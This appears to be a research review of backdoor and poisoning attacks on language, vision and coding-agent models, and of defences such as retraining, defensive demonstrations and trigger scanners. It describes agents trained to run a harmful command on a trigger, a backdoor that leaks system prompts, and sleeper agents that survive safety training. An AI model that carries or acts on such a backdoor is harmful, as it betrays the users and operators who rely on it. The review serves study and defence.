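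In some versions, the attacker wanted the models to produce any member of a category instead of one fixed word. The ten poisoned poems about years contained seven different years, but the models used 39 different years on average, 82% of which had not appeared in the poisoned poems. The models had learned a rule, "mention a year from this period", from ten examples. They did not generalize this way with people's names and mostly repeated the ones they had seen. Success with names was only 12.7%, even with five mentions per poem.

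However, this is limited evidence about unseen prompts, because the new titles came from the same dataset task as the poisoned examples and used its standard instruction. Sun and colleagues did not report what happens when a user asks for a poem in different words, whereas Kandpal and colleagues used their 12 prompts mainly to test the effect of different wording.

The difference may also help explain why the two groups disagree about the effect of model size. Kandpal and colleagues found that backdoors in larger models were more robust to new prompts, and Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with size in their poisoned agents. Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship between size and success. A larger model is better at recognising a task in unfamiliar wording, which helps the attacker only if the wording changes.

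The effect of the training method is also unsettled. Sun and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. On three models, the attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA and 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They suggest that full training dilutes the effect of ten examples, but they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which could account for some of the gap. By contrast, the supplement to *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* recommends limiting the number of trainable weights as a defence. In its experiment on LLaVA, a vision-language model, only about 3 million weights were trainable, and no attack succeeded more than 3.2% of the time. Together, the two results don't support a general rule that training fewer weights is safer.

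### Agents in unfamiliar software

A coding agent's prompt is much longer than a request for a poem because the software that runs the agent, called a harness, supplies instructions and a list of tools, then adds file contents and command results as the work proceeds. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two current models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to run a harmful command when a trigger appeared in something the agent read. They tested the models on coding tasks of the kind used in training and on five public code repositories that were not used in training.

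At a nominal poisoning rate of 25%, the lower of the two main rates Syros and colleagues tested, the attack succeeded in 85.9% to 100% of trials on the familiar tasks but in only 32.7% to 63.4% on the new repositories. At the higher rate, 50%, success on the new repositories rose to between 84.1% and 94.8%. Both poisoning rates are high, though the poisoned share of the whole training set is lower, about 17% and 25%, because Syros and colleagues count poisoned examples relative to the clean ones and then add a clean counterpart for each. In a preliminary test with one of the harmful commands, the attack never succeeded on the new repositories at nominal rates of 10% or less, even where it sometimes worked on familiar tasks. An attacker who tested only on familiar tasks would badly overestimate how well such a backdoor works on new repositories, and the same caution applies to the success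 rates in *PoisonForge*.

Written reasoning about the trigger helped the backdoor carry over to new repositories. The models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned examples included a remark that the trigger was present and called for the command. When Syros and colleagues removed these remarks, the attack's success rate on the new repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger, although the larger model still ran the command on 60.9% of familiar tasks.

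In Hu and colleagues' experiments with poisoned pretraining data, as in the study above, a rule expressed in words survived a change of setting better than examples of the behaviour alone. Documents that stated the hidden rule in prose gave their largest model its 92.7% success rate, while mock conversations that demonstrated it gave only 3.2%. File paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data worked as well as those that had.

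A backdoor can also reveal a prompt that its maker has never seen. In one *MetaBackdoor* experiment, the backdoor made the model reveal its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, whenever the user's message was long enough. The poisoned training examples contained ten common system prompts. When the operator later installed a new, private one, the model revealed that prompt rather than one from its training.

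Syros and colleagues also tested their agents in harnesses they had not used for the poisoning. In Claude Code, which they had used to create the poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time with the smaller model and 91.0% with the larger. It still worked in unfamiliar harnesses without adjustment, but less often the more their tools differed from Claude Code's. An attacker can instead train the backdoor to work in only one harness, so a safety test in a different harness from the victim's could miss it.

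## Can a trigger break one vision task and leave the others working?

Abad and colleagues tried to build a backdoor that breaks only one task in Painter, the model that takes its task from an example pair in a four-image grid. The trigger damaged the chosen task in every model they tested, but whether the other tasks kept working depended on which task they chose. Backdoors planted through low-light enhancement (brightening dark photographs) and deraining (removing rain from photographs) did little damage to other tasks. A backdoor planted through semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category, also ruined depth estimation and a second kind of segmentation.

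### Tying a green square to a task

The attacker in these experiments downloads a public model, retrains it on poisoned data and offers the altered version for others to download. Abad and colleagues started from a trained copy of Painter with 371 million weights and retrained it for 5 to 10 passes over the data.

They poisoned a quarter of the chosen task's samples, changing only the bottom row of each grid. The top row kept its example pair, which for deraining might be a rainy street and the same street without the rain. In the bottom row, they put a green square in the top left corner of the query photograph, covering a tenth of it, and replaced the correct output with a plain green picture. They then trained Painter as usual. To do well, the model had to paint green when the square was present and remove the rain when it was absent.

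The intended rule was "paint green if the square is present and the example pair shows deraining". But the square appeared only in deraining samples, so the simpler rule "paint green if the square is present" fitted the poisoned data just as well.

A green output means something different in each task. Wang and colleagues read depth from a picture by averaging its three colour channels. Pure green is (0, 255, 0), which averages 85, so on their 10-metre scale a plain green picture would represent a flat surface 3.33 metres away. In semantic segmentation, the same picture would assign every pixel to one category.

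Abad and colleagues made no attempt at stealth, and anyone who looked at a plain green picture would see that something was wrong. Tran and Nguyen tried to hide their backdoor, which makes the model answer the attacker's question instead of the user's. Their trigger is faint noise like the noise cameras produce in poor light, and they choose a hidden question that suits almost any picture. "Which sport are the people playing?" would be a bad choice, because most pictures show no sport and the model would keep giving the same refusal.

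### Reading the degradation figures

Abad and colleagues score semantic segmentation by mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each category, they divide the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area that the two regions cover, and then average over the categories. A perfect result is 1. The original model scored 0.49 on ordinary photographs, and the model with the segmentation backdoor scored 0.05 on photographs with the green square, so the degradation was

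$$\Delta = \frac{0.49 - 0.05}{0.49} \times 100 = 89.8\%.$$

The same formula gives less intuitive results for the other tasks. For restored photographs, the main score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and MSE is the mean squared error of the pixels, then

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}\right).$$

This scale is logarithmic, so a loss of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. When the low-light score fell from 22.26 to 12.84 decibels, the degradation was 42.3%, but the squared error grew almost ninefold. Depth estimation uses error measures, which start near zero and have no upper limit, so its degradation can be far more than 100%. Segmentation is scored by mIoU, which can't fall by more than 100%. Comparing a percentage for depth with one for segmentation therefore makes little sense.

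### One poisoned task

Abad and colleagues made three backdoored models, each poisoned through a different task. The table gives their scores on pictures with the green square. Higher scores are better except for depth, which is scored by the typical error in metres.

| Task tested | Original model, no square | Segmentation poisoned | Low-light poisoned | Deraining poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
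| Semantic segmentation (mIoU) | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Low-light enhancement (PSNR) | 22.26 | 14.95 | 12.84 | 18.19 |
| Deraining (PSNR) | 27.01 | 20.54 | 21.72 | 11.90 |
| Denoising (PSNR) | 22.89 | 13.19 | 16.19 | 15.05 |
| Depth error (metres) | 0.28 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Single-object segmentation (mIoU) | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Abad and colleagues state in their abstract that the trigger affects only the chosen task. That is roughly true of the low-light and deraining backdoors. Semantic segmentation hardly changed from the original model, and single-object segmentation, in which the model picks out the object indicated by the example pair, improved slightly. But the other restoration tasks lost between 18% and 34% of their PSNR. By the paper's own 30% threshold for a successful attack, the deraining backdoor also succeeds against denoising, where the score fell by 34%,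 and depth estimation, where the error rose by 32%.

The segmentation backdoor doesn't fit the claim at all. Single-object segmentation performance fell by 97%, and the depth error nearly quadrupled, from 28 centimetres to 1.1 metres. Abad and colleagues acknowledge these effects in the body of the paper and suggest that depth estimation and segmentation rely on some of the same information. Single-object segmentation may be more directly linked to the poisoned task, because its example pairs also show a photograph and a coloured mask. If Painter mostly selects among tasks it learned in training, as Halady and colleagues found, a single-object pair may lead it to use the segmentation skill that the attacker poisoned.

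The number of poisoned images probably isn't the whole explanation. The two backdoors used fairly similar numbers, 5,000 for segmentation and 3,250 for deraining, yet the deraining backdoor left both kinds of segmentation intact.

The denoising figures require particular caution. Wang and colleagues measured 38.88 decibels for Painter, while Abad and colleagues measured 22.89 for the original model on the same collection of noisy photographs. Such a large gap suggests that they ran the test differently, so it is hard to say what a further fall from 22.89 means.

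### How much of the damage comes from the backdoor?

The degradation formula compares two different models as well as two kinds of picture, so the result includes any harm from the retraining and any harm the square would do to a model with no backdoor.

Retraining harmed the models even when the square was absent. Abad and colleagues write that performance without the trigger fell by at most 4.96%, but their table shows that the depth error rose by 14% to 21% in the three models. In the model with the deraining backdoor, the depth error was 0.34 metres without the square and 0.37 with it. Most of the apparent spill-over into depth estimation was therefore present without the trigger. The segmentation backdoor also reduced the single-object segmentation score from 0.73 to 0.61 without the square, a small drop compared with the fall to 0.02 with it.

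The square lowers image quality even without a backdoor, because it hides part of the picture. Suppose an untampered model brightens a dark photograph perfectly but leaves the square in place, and the colours there are wrong by half the full range. The mean squared error is 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, which gives a PSNR of 16.0 decibels, 28% below the original model's 22.26.

An extended 2026 version of Abad and colleagues' paper measured this effect, according to an AI-written review reproduced in *AppliedScientist* (2026). Adding the square to pictures lowered an untampered model's PSNR by 22% to 42%. If low-light enhancement lost 22%, the square alone would reduce its score from 22.26 to 17.4 decibels, and the backdoor would account for the rest of the fall to 12.84. If it lost 42%, the square alone would reduce the score to 12.9, and the backdoor would explain almost none of the loss. According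 to the review, the extended version also introduces measures that remove this effect, and it reproduces the attack and its spread between tasks on SegGPT.

The segmentation backdoor itself must have caused nearly all of the collapse in segmentation and depth estimation. In the models with the low-light and deraining backdoors, the same square left both kinds of segmentation almost unchanged and added only 1 to 3 centimetres to the depth errors. The square may explain much of the apparent spill-over on the restoration tasks. If so, the low-light and deraining backdoors were more precise than they appear in the table.

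A fall in PSNR also doesn't prove that the output turned green. A plain green picture scores only 6 decibels against a uniform mid-grey one, and would score about as badly against many ordinary photographs. The low-light backdoor averaged 12.84 decibels, which suggests that it turned only some pictures green, or turned many only partly green.

An attacker who wanted the backdoor to affect only segmentation could add counterexamples to the training data. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) tests this approach on language models, where backdoors also affect tasks unrelated to the attacker's target. The method takes sentences from other classification tasks, replaces the first word of each with the trigger, and keeps the correct label. The model is then trained on these sentences alongside the poisoned ones. The equivalent for Painter would be a photograph containing the green square, paired with a correct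 depth map. Abad and colleagues included no such examples in their training data, so their results don't show how well a more careful attacker could limit the backdoor to segmentation.

### Two poisoned tasks

Abad and colleagues also tried to achieve the opposite, a task-agnostic backdoor. They poisoned one task, then retrained the same model on a second poisoned task, in the hope that it would learn to respond to the square in general. Three tasks in either order gave six combinations. These are the results with the square present:

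| First task, then second | Semantic segmentation (mIoU) | Deraining (PSNR) | Relative depth error | Single-object segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no square | 0.49 | 27.01 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Segmentation, low-light | 0.02 | 19.64 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Segmentation, deraining | 0.31 | 10.13 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Low-light, segmentation | 0.16 | 10.64 | 1.14 | 0.00 |
| Low-light, deraining | 0.48 | 10.55 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
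| Deraining, low-light | 0.47 | 10.98 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Deraining, segmentation | 0.22 | 10.50 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The abstract reports a maximum degradation of "13×". This figure comes from the relative depth error, which is the average error as a fraction of the true distance. It rose from 0.08 to 1.17, an increase of 13.6 times the original error. The other tasks could not have produced such a number because their scores can only fall to zero.

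Abad and colleagues describe the attack as working on any task, including tasks the model never saw in training. They tested only one such task, single-object segmentation. Performance on it collapsed for three of the six combinations of poisoned tasks, and all three included semantic segmentation, the trained task it most resembles. When they poisoned only low-light enhancement and deraining, performance on the unseen task did not collapse. The experiments show that a backdoor can break an unseen task similar to a poisoned one, but not that it can break any task.

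One of the three successful models also did so poorly on clean pictures that a buyer who tested it would probably reject it. After poisoning through low-light enhancement and then segmentation, it scored only 15.72 decibels on deraining without the square, compared with 27.01 for the original model, and its semantic segmentation score fell from 0.49 to 0.37.

The order of the two tasks seemed to matter. When segmentation came before deraining, the relative depth error reached 1.17 and single-object segmentation fell to zero. With the order reversed, the depth error was 0.12 and single-object segmentation was unharmed. Abad and colleagues conclude that an attacker should begin with the larger and more complex task, whose features the backdoor can then use. But the square also severely degraded depth estimation and single-object segmentation in the model poisoned through low-light enhancement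 first and segmentation second, which doesn't fit this advice. There was only one model for each combination, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Training on both tasks at once gave results much like training on them in turn, but Abad and colleagues tried this only with low-light enhancement and deraining, where order had made less difference.

They also tried to plant the backdoor through a task that Painter had never learned, adding colour to black-and-white photographs. The square then damaged the restoration tasks but had no effect on semantic or single-object segmentation. The model also became worse without the square. When they poisoned every colouring sample instead of a quarter of them, the model's depth error was 0.87 metres without the square and 0.88 with it, both about three times the original error. Since the model had seen no clean examples of the new task,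 little in its training linked the damage to the square.

### What "0.06% of the training data" means

Abad and colleagues emphasise a poisoning rate of 0.06%, or 121 samples out of about 191,000. This figure is correct but easy to misread, because the 191,000 samples are the data for all the tasks in Painter's original training, which ended before the attack began. The low-light collection contains only 485 pictures, so the 121 poisoned samples are 25% of the chosen task's data. Abad and colleagues report that lower rates had little effect.

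| Poisoned task | Poisoned samples | Share of that task's data | Share of all training data | Fall in the task's main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-light enhancement | 121 | 25% | 0.06% | 42.3% |
| Deraining | 3,250 | 25% | 1.7% | 55.9% |
| Semantic segmentation | 5,000 | 25% | 2.6% | 89.8% |

The reduction of "up to 55.94%" was for deraining, which used 3,250 samples. The paper's conclusion puts that figure next to the 0.06%, as if 121 samples could achieve it.

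This attacker also has far more power than someone who slips a few pictures into a public dataset. Abad and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the weights and carries out the retraining. In Souly and colleagues' attack, by contrast, the 250 documents are mixed into a large dataset that somebody else uses to train a model. The vision experiments don't show whether 121 pictures would be enough under those conditions.

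### Prompts that a user has to train

An example pair is only one way to prompt a vision model. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompts that change the pixels of the input from prompts that add tokens inside the network. A prompt can be fixed, such as a point or box that a user draws around an object, or learned, which means that training adjusts the prompt's numbers until the model performs well on a labelled dataset.

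The type of prompt can affect how well a trigger works, even when the task stays the same. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) tests a backdoor in SAM2, which traces a chosen object through a video. When the user marked the object with a single point, the attack succeeded 92.8% to 95.4% of the time, depending on where in the picture the trigger was. When the user supplied a mask of the whole object, it succeeded 46.0% to 48.3% of the time. The mask already contained most of the answer, so the backdoor had more to override.

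Learned prompts and demonstrations both leave the model's weights unchanged, and differ mainly in how the user obtains them. A demonstration is an ordinary example that a person can choose and read, and the model can use it immediately. A learned prompt needs training data and many rounds of adjustment, and its pixels need not form a recognisable image. Wang and colleagues compared the two in Painter by replacing the example pair with adjustable numbers. The depth error was 0.291 metres with a random example pair, 0.288 with the best pair they found in a search and 0.286 with a learned prompt, so training the prompt reduced the error very little in a model that could already do the task. A learned prompt can also give a new task to a model that has no in-context learning.

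*Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) describes how an attacker can hide a backdoor in the learned prompt. The attack can become much weaker when the trigger is far from the prompt in the picture, and it fails if users train their own prompts. In *BADBONE*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) put the backdoor in the model's weights instead, so users activate it by training their own prompts.

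Their models had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. To reuse such a model for ten new classes, the user assigns ten of its outputs to them and ignores the rest. The user then trains a single frame, 30 pixels wide, that goes inside the edge of every 224-by-224-pixel picture. The frame contains 69,840 adjustable numbers.

The attacker can't know these numbers in advance but can imitate the process that produces them. Yang and colleagues do so in two alternating steps. They first freeze the model and train a frame as the user would, on pictures similar to the user's. Next, they freeze the frame and retrain the model to minimise

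$$\ell = \gamma\,\ell_{\text{trigger}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{ImageNet}}.$$

The first term penalises the model when it fails to assign the attacker's class to a picture that has both the frame and the trigger (a small white square). The second keeps the model accurate on the new task, and the third keeps it accurate on ImageNet. All three weights, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, were 1 in the main experiments. With only the trigger term, the attack succeeded every time, but the model was useless for anything else. Yang and colleagues ran the two steps twice because the attack succeeded only about 80% of the time after one round.

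They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a widely used network called ResNet50. After the user had trained a frame, the backdoored model labelled 98.66% of triggered pictures as automobiles, compared with 12.44% for a model without the backdoor. On clean pictures, the backdoored model was 91.04% accurate and the other 51.58%, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored model on similar pictures. A user who chose between them on this score would pick the one with the backdoor. However, the backdoored model's accuracy on ImageNet had fallen from 76.15% to 72.03%, which a careful user could notice.

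The backdoor also worked when the user's learned prompt was a patch on the picture instead of a frame. With a patch, a smaller model, ResNet18, gave the attacker's class 97.28% of the time. The rate was 97.64% when the attacker had a different collection of everyday photographs in place of CIFAR-10. But the attack requires the user to assign the old outputs to the new classes as the model's instructions recommend.

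Yang and colleagues say that the backdoor stays inactive unless both the trigger and a learned prompt are present. To check this, they put the trigger on ImageNet photographs and used the models without a prompt. The models predicted the attacker's class 0.10% of the time, about what one would expect for one class in a thousand. But another result from the same test looks wrong. They report that the backdoored ResNet50 misclassified 24.16% of these photographs, exactly the same as the original model. Without the trigger, the backdoored model misclassified 28% of ImageNet photographs, so the trigger would have to have made it more accurate. The backdoored and original versions of the other two networks also match exactly. One possible explanation is that they measured the original models both times, in which case the 0.10% would not be evidence about the backdoor. The test also changed the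 photographs and removed the prompt together, so even a correct result wouldn't show which change had kept the backdoor inactive.

There is little evidence about whether this backdoor stays within one task. In the most relevant experiment, Yang and colleagues planted it through a task that sorts faces by gender, then trained a prompt for CIFAR-10. They report a success rate of 79.26%, but the model's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures was only 11.50%, compared with 10% for random guessing. A model that gave the attacker's class for most pictures, with or without the trigger, could produce both numbers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the backdoor spread to the second task.

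### A switch in the provider's hands

SWARM, the attack in *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, gives the attacker more direct control. A user sends training pictures to a cloud service, which trains a prompt of 50 tokens inside the network for the user's task and runs the finished model. A malicious provider also trains an extra token, called the switch token, which it can add or remove at any time. The original model's weights never change.

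The provider trains the ordinary tokens to classify every picture correctly, with or without the trigger. It then freezes those tokens and trains the switch token to produce the attacker's class for triggered pictures and the correct class for clean ones. A further penalty keeps the model's internal representation of a clean picture close to what it would be without the switch token. The provider also trains the trigger, a faint pattern that changes no pixel by more than 4 brightness levels out of 255, so that it works in both modes.

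Averaged over 17 image-classification tasks, the results were as follows:

| | Pictures without the trigger | Pictures with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Switch token absent | 61.50% correct | 60.82% correct |
| Switch token present | 59.95% correct | 97.90% in the attacker's class |

A prompt without any attack was 61.48% accurate, so the switch token lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 1.5 points, and leaving it out did not lower accuracy at all. The token had to be separate. When the researchers used the same tokens for both purposes on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy on clean pictures fell from about 76% to 37%, and the attack succeeded only 66% of the time.

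SWARM achieves the separation that Abad and colleagues' segmentation backdoor lacked, but only between two modes of one task. The provider turns the backdoor on and off with a switch token, so the model doesn't have to recognise the user's task from an example pair. This requires much stronger assumptions. The provider can't alter the user's pictures, so someone else has to submit one with the trigger while the switch token is in place. A provider with this much control could also return a false answer directly. The switch does let the provider hand over a model that behaves normally while the user tests it, even if the user has obtained the trigger.

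## How can a user find or remove a prompt-dependent backdoor?

Someone who downloads a model can retrain it or inspect its weights, but someone who uses it over the internet can usually change only the prompt. Retraining has worked well on one language model and poorly on Painter. Changing the prompt weakens some backdoors greatly but barely affects others. Scanners can now recover some unknown triggers from language models, but they test each candidate on only a few kinds of prompt, so they could miss a backdoor tied to one task.

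### Retraining the weights

Kandpal and colleagues gave a backdoored copy of GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion weights, 500 more training steps on ordinary text. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and the original training took 400,000. A user can do this without labelled examples and without knowing the trigger. The results depended on the text:

| Model | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
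|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 6% | 83% |
| With the backdoor | 97% | 93% |
| Retrained on web pages | 13% | 86% |
| Retrained on books | 6% | 87% |
| Retrained on Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |

Training the backdoor for longer did not make it harder to remove. However, retraining also removed more than half of the accuracy the model had gained from the attacker's training on the task.

The 37% may overstate how much of the backdoor survived, because ordinary mistakes could account for part of it. If the task was sentiment classification, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, an accuracy of 73% means 27 mistakes in every 100 reviews. In the extreme case, all 27 would be positive reviews that the model called negative, which is 54% of the positive reviews, even without a trigger. To tell how much of the backdoor survived, we would need to know how often the retrained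 model gave the attacker's label to clean reviews.

Abad and colleagues had less success with Painter. They retrained each backdoored model for five passes over clean data from the poisoned task, using 1%, 10% or all of that data. The table shows how far the task's main score fell, compared with the original model, when the green square was present:

| Poisoned task | Pictures in the full dataset | Before retraining | After retraining on 10% | After retraining on all |
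|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation (mIoU) | 20,000 | 89.8% | 87.8% | 73.5% |
| Deraining (PSNR) | 13,000 | 55.9% | 57.4% | 30.5% |
| Low-light enhancement (PSNR) | 485 | 42.3% | 42.2% | 38.9% |

The paper says that retraining removed the backdoor from the two simpler tasks, deraining and low-light enhancement. The PSNR figures don't support this, since both are still above the paper's own 30% threshold for a successful attack. Deraining looks better on SSIM, a measure of how closely two pictures match in brightness, contrast and structure, where the loss fell from more than 52% to 16.47%. The low-light result may reflect the amount of retraining more than the backdoor. Five passes over 485 pictures amount to only 2,425 training examples, compared with 100,000 for segmentation.

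A real user wouldn't know which task the attacker had chosen. When Abad and colleagues took the model with the deraining backdoor and retrained it on all the segmentation data, the SSIM loss on deraining was 43.53%. The segmentation dataset is larger than the deraining one, so a shortage of images can't explain why this worked less well than retraining on deraining data.

Two differences could explain why the language model recovered and Painter did not. Kandpal and colleagues' attack included a penalty that kept the weights close to their original values, which may have left less for retraining to undo. Abad and colleagues trained Painter without one. The retraining data also differed, since ordinary text exercises many of a language model's skills at once, while Abad and colleagues retrained Painter on one task at a time. They recommend using the largest possible combination of datasets,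 but did not test this.

The measures also differ. An attack success rate falls to nearly zero when a backdoor is gone, but a picture partly covered by a green square scores badly even in an untampered model. The square alone lowers PSNR by an estimated 22% to 42% (see the previous section), which is large enough to explain the losses that remained on deraining and low-light enhancement, but it does little harm to segmentation.

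Someone could separate these explanations by retraining Painter on its whole original mix of tasks and comparing it with an untampered model that sees the same square. The language results also have a gap, because Kandpal and colleagues give one success rate for each kind of text, which doesn't show whether the backdoor survived under some of their 12 other prompts.

Yang and colleagues tested retraining on the backdoor that becomes active once a user trains a frame of pixels around the picture. They used NAD, which retrains the model on clean pictures and then uses the result as a teacher for a second round. The attack on ResNet50 succeeded 98.66% of the time before retraining and 99.10% afterwards. None of the clean pictures had a frame, so the retraining may not have changed how the model handles framed pictures. But retraining on web pages and books worked for Kandpal and colleagues,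 even though those weren't classification prompts either.

Yang and colleagues also tried CLP, which removes suspicious parts of the network. They report that it stopped the attack on ResNet18, but they count it as a failure because accuracy on the user's task fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. That seems too harsh, because an untampered ResNet18 scored only 54.10% on the same task, so the user lost little except the extra accuracy that came with the backdoor.

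Safety training is a less promising way to remove a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoored language models, called "sleeper agents", kept their backdoors after further training on good answers, training with rewards, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Training on such prompts also made the backdoors harder to detect. A newer method disturbs the model's internal activity during training instead of its prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this improved removal even when the trigger was unknown, but the result covers only the models tested.

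### Choosing a safer prompt

Changing the prompt may not protect a user who has no access to the weights. Abad and colleagues tried 485 example pairs with the low-light backdoor, and none resisted it. On pictures with the green square, the PSNR was 7.2 decibels with the worst pair and 7.5 with the best, compared with about 22 on clean pictures. No average over these pairs could reach the 12.84 decibels that the paper reports elsewhere for the same attack, so the two tests must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain. The pairs were also very alike, since each showed a dark photograph and a brighter copy.

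Kandpal and colleagues made the attack succeed less often by inserting the trigger into the demonstrations and keeping the correct labels, which showed the model that the trigger word had nothing to do with the answer. The attack's success rate fell further as more demonstrations contained the trigger. The effect was weaker in larger models, perhaps because they rely more on their training and less on the prompt. To use this method, the user has to know the trigger, and a user who knows it could delete it from the queries instead. For Painter, the equivalent would be an example pair with the green square in the photograph and a correct output beside it, but Abad and colleagues tried only clean pairs.

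Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, used demonstrations that don't require knowledge of the trigger. The developer of an application keeps a small pool of correctly labelled examples and adds some to every query. In the most effective version, each example also includes a short explanation of its label, written by ChatGPT. Mo and colleagues tested this on copies of Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, after poisoning 10% of the fine-tuning data. The table shows the attack success rates for two of their three datasets:

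| Trigger | Film reviews, no defence | Film reviews, with demonstrations | Question types, no defence | Question types, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.1% | 10.3% | 99.2% | 12.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.0% | 52.9% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Biblical style | 69.1% | 27.6% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 100% | 40.5% | 100% | 0.2% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed on film reviews but fell by 7 to 9 points on question types. When the trigger was a fixed sentence or an unusual sentence structure, translating the film review into Chinese and back worked slightly better than the defence. The number of demonstrations may also matter. Mo and colleagues used five per class, or 10 for film reviews and 30 for the six question types, and the defence usually worked better on question types.

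These results are hard to reconcile with Kandpal and colleagues' experiments, in which GPT-J's sentiment backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time under all 12 new prompts, even though every test prompt contained four correctly labelled demonstrations. Four demonstrations may be too few, Llama 2 may follow demonstrations more closely than GPT-J, or the penalty in Kandpal and colleagues' training may have produced a backdoor that carries over better to prompts with demonstrations. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running both attacks on the same model.

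The developer also has to know which task the user wants, which is difficult for open-ended queries, as Mo and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore took 84 question-and-answer pairs from 28 other tasks and used the pairs most likely to influence each answer. With Llama 3, this also weakened the film-review backdoors, in some cases more than real film-review demonstrations did. Because examples of other tasks helped, the benefit can't come only from showing the model how to judge a review. The extra text may work partly by making the prompt look less like the ones in the poisoned training data.

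A user can also have the model check its own first answer. On film reviews, this reduced the attack's success rate from 95–100% to 1–38%, depending on the trigger, and barely changed accuracy on clean inputs.

### Why standard scanners missed BADBONE

A scanner examines a finished model for signs of a backdoor. Yang and colleagues ran three scanners on six backdoored image classifiers. In half of the classifiers, the trigger always produced one chosen class. In the other half, it moved each picture to the next class in the list.

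Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for a small patch that makes the model assign any picture to that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an unusually small patch. A score above 2 counts as suspicious, and the six models scored between 1.03 and 1.45. ABS stimulates neurons one at a time and looks for any that can force a particular answer. It also flagged none of the six models.

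MNTD, which trains classifiers on 200 clean and 200 backdoored models to tell the two apart, did better on one network. Of its 50 classifiers, 98% flagged the BiT-M-RN50 network with the one-class backdoor, but only 2% flagged the equivalent ResNet18 and ResNet50. Yang and colleagues give no result for a clean BiT-M-RN50, so the BiT-M-RN50 detection could have been a false alarm.

They attribute the failures to the backdoor's need for a learned prompt as well as a trigger. But they ran these three scanners on models that already had the learned prompt, so only the trigger was missing, as in any search for a static backdoor. A simpler explanation for the models that move each picture to the next class is that Neural Cleanse looks for one class that is unusually easy to reach, and those backdoors don't have one. It remains unclear why the scanners failed on the one-class backdoors. Running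 the same scanners on static backdoors in the same networks would show whether the prompt contributed.

### Searching a language model for an unknown trigger

Neural Cleanse can examine ten classes one by one, but a language model may have more than 32,000 tokens to choose from at every step. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, reduce the search by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned training data. They give it only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output and gives each candidate $x$ a score:

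$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

Here $P$ is a set of test prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms. The first term is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low when the output becomes unusually predictable, and the third when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's responses.

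The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor, almost regardless of their position in the prompt.

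The scanner could miss a prompt-dependent backdoor because of its prompt set $P$. For the models with a fixed output, $P$ consisted of 27 simple questions, three for scoring candidate triggers and 24 for checking them. A backdoor that acts only during sentiment classification should not activate on any of them. Its trigger might appear in the leaked text, but the scanner would then score it as harmless. A defender could add prompts for other tasks to $P$, but scanning would take more computation. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers and did not study triggers that depend on the context.

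The leak may also be smaller when the trigger is not a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it. This result comes from a single sampling setting, so it casts doubt on the idea behind the scanner but is not a full test of it.

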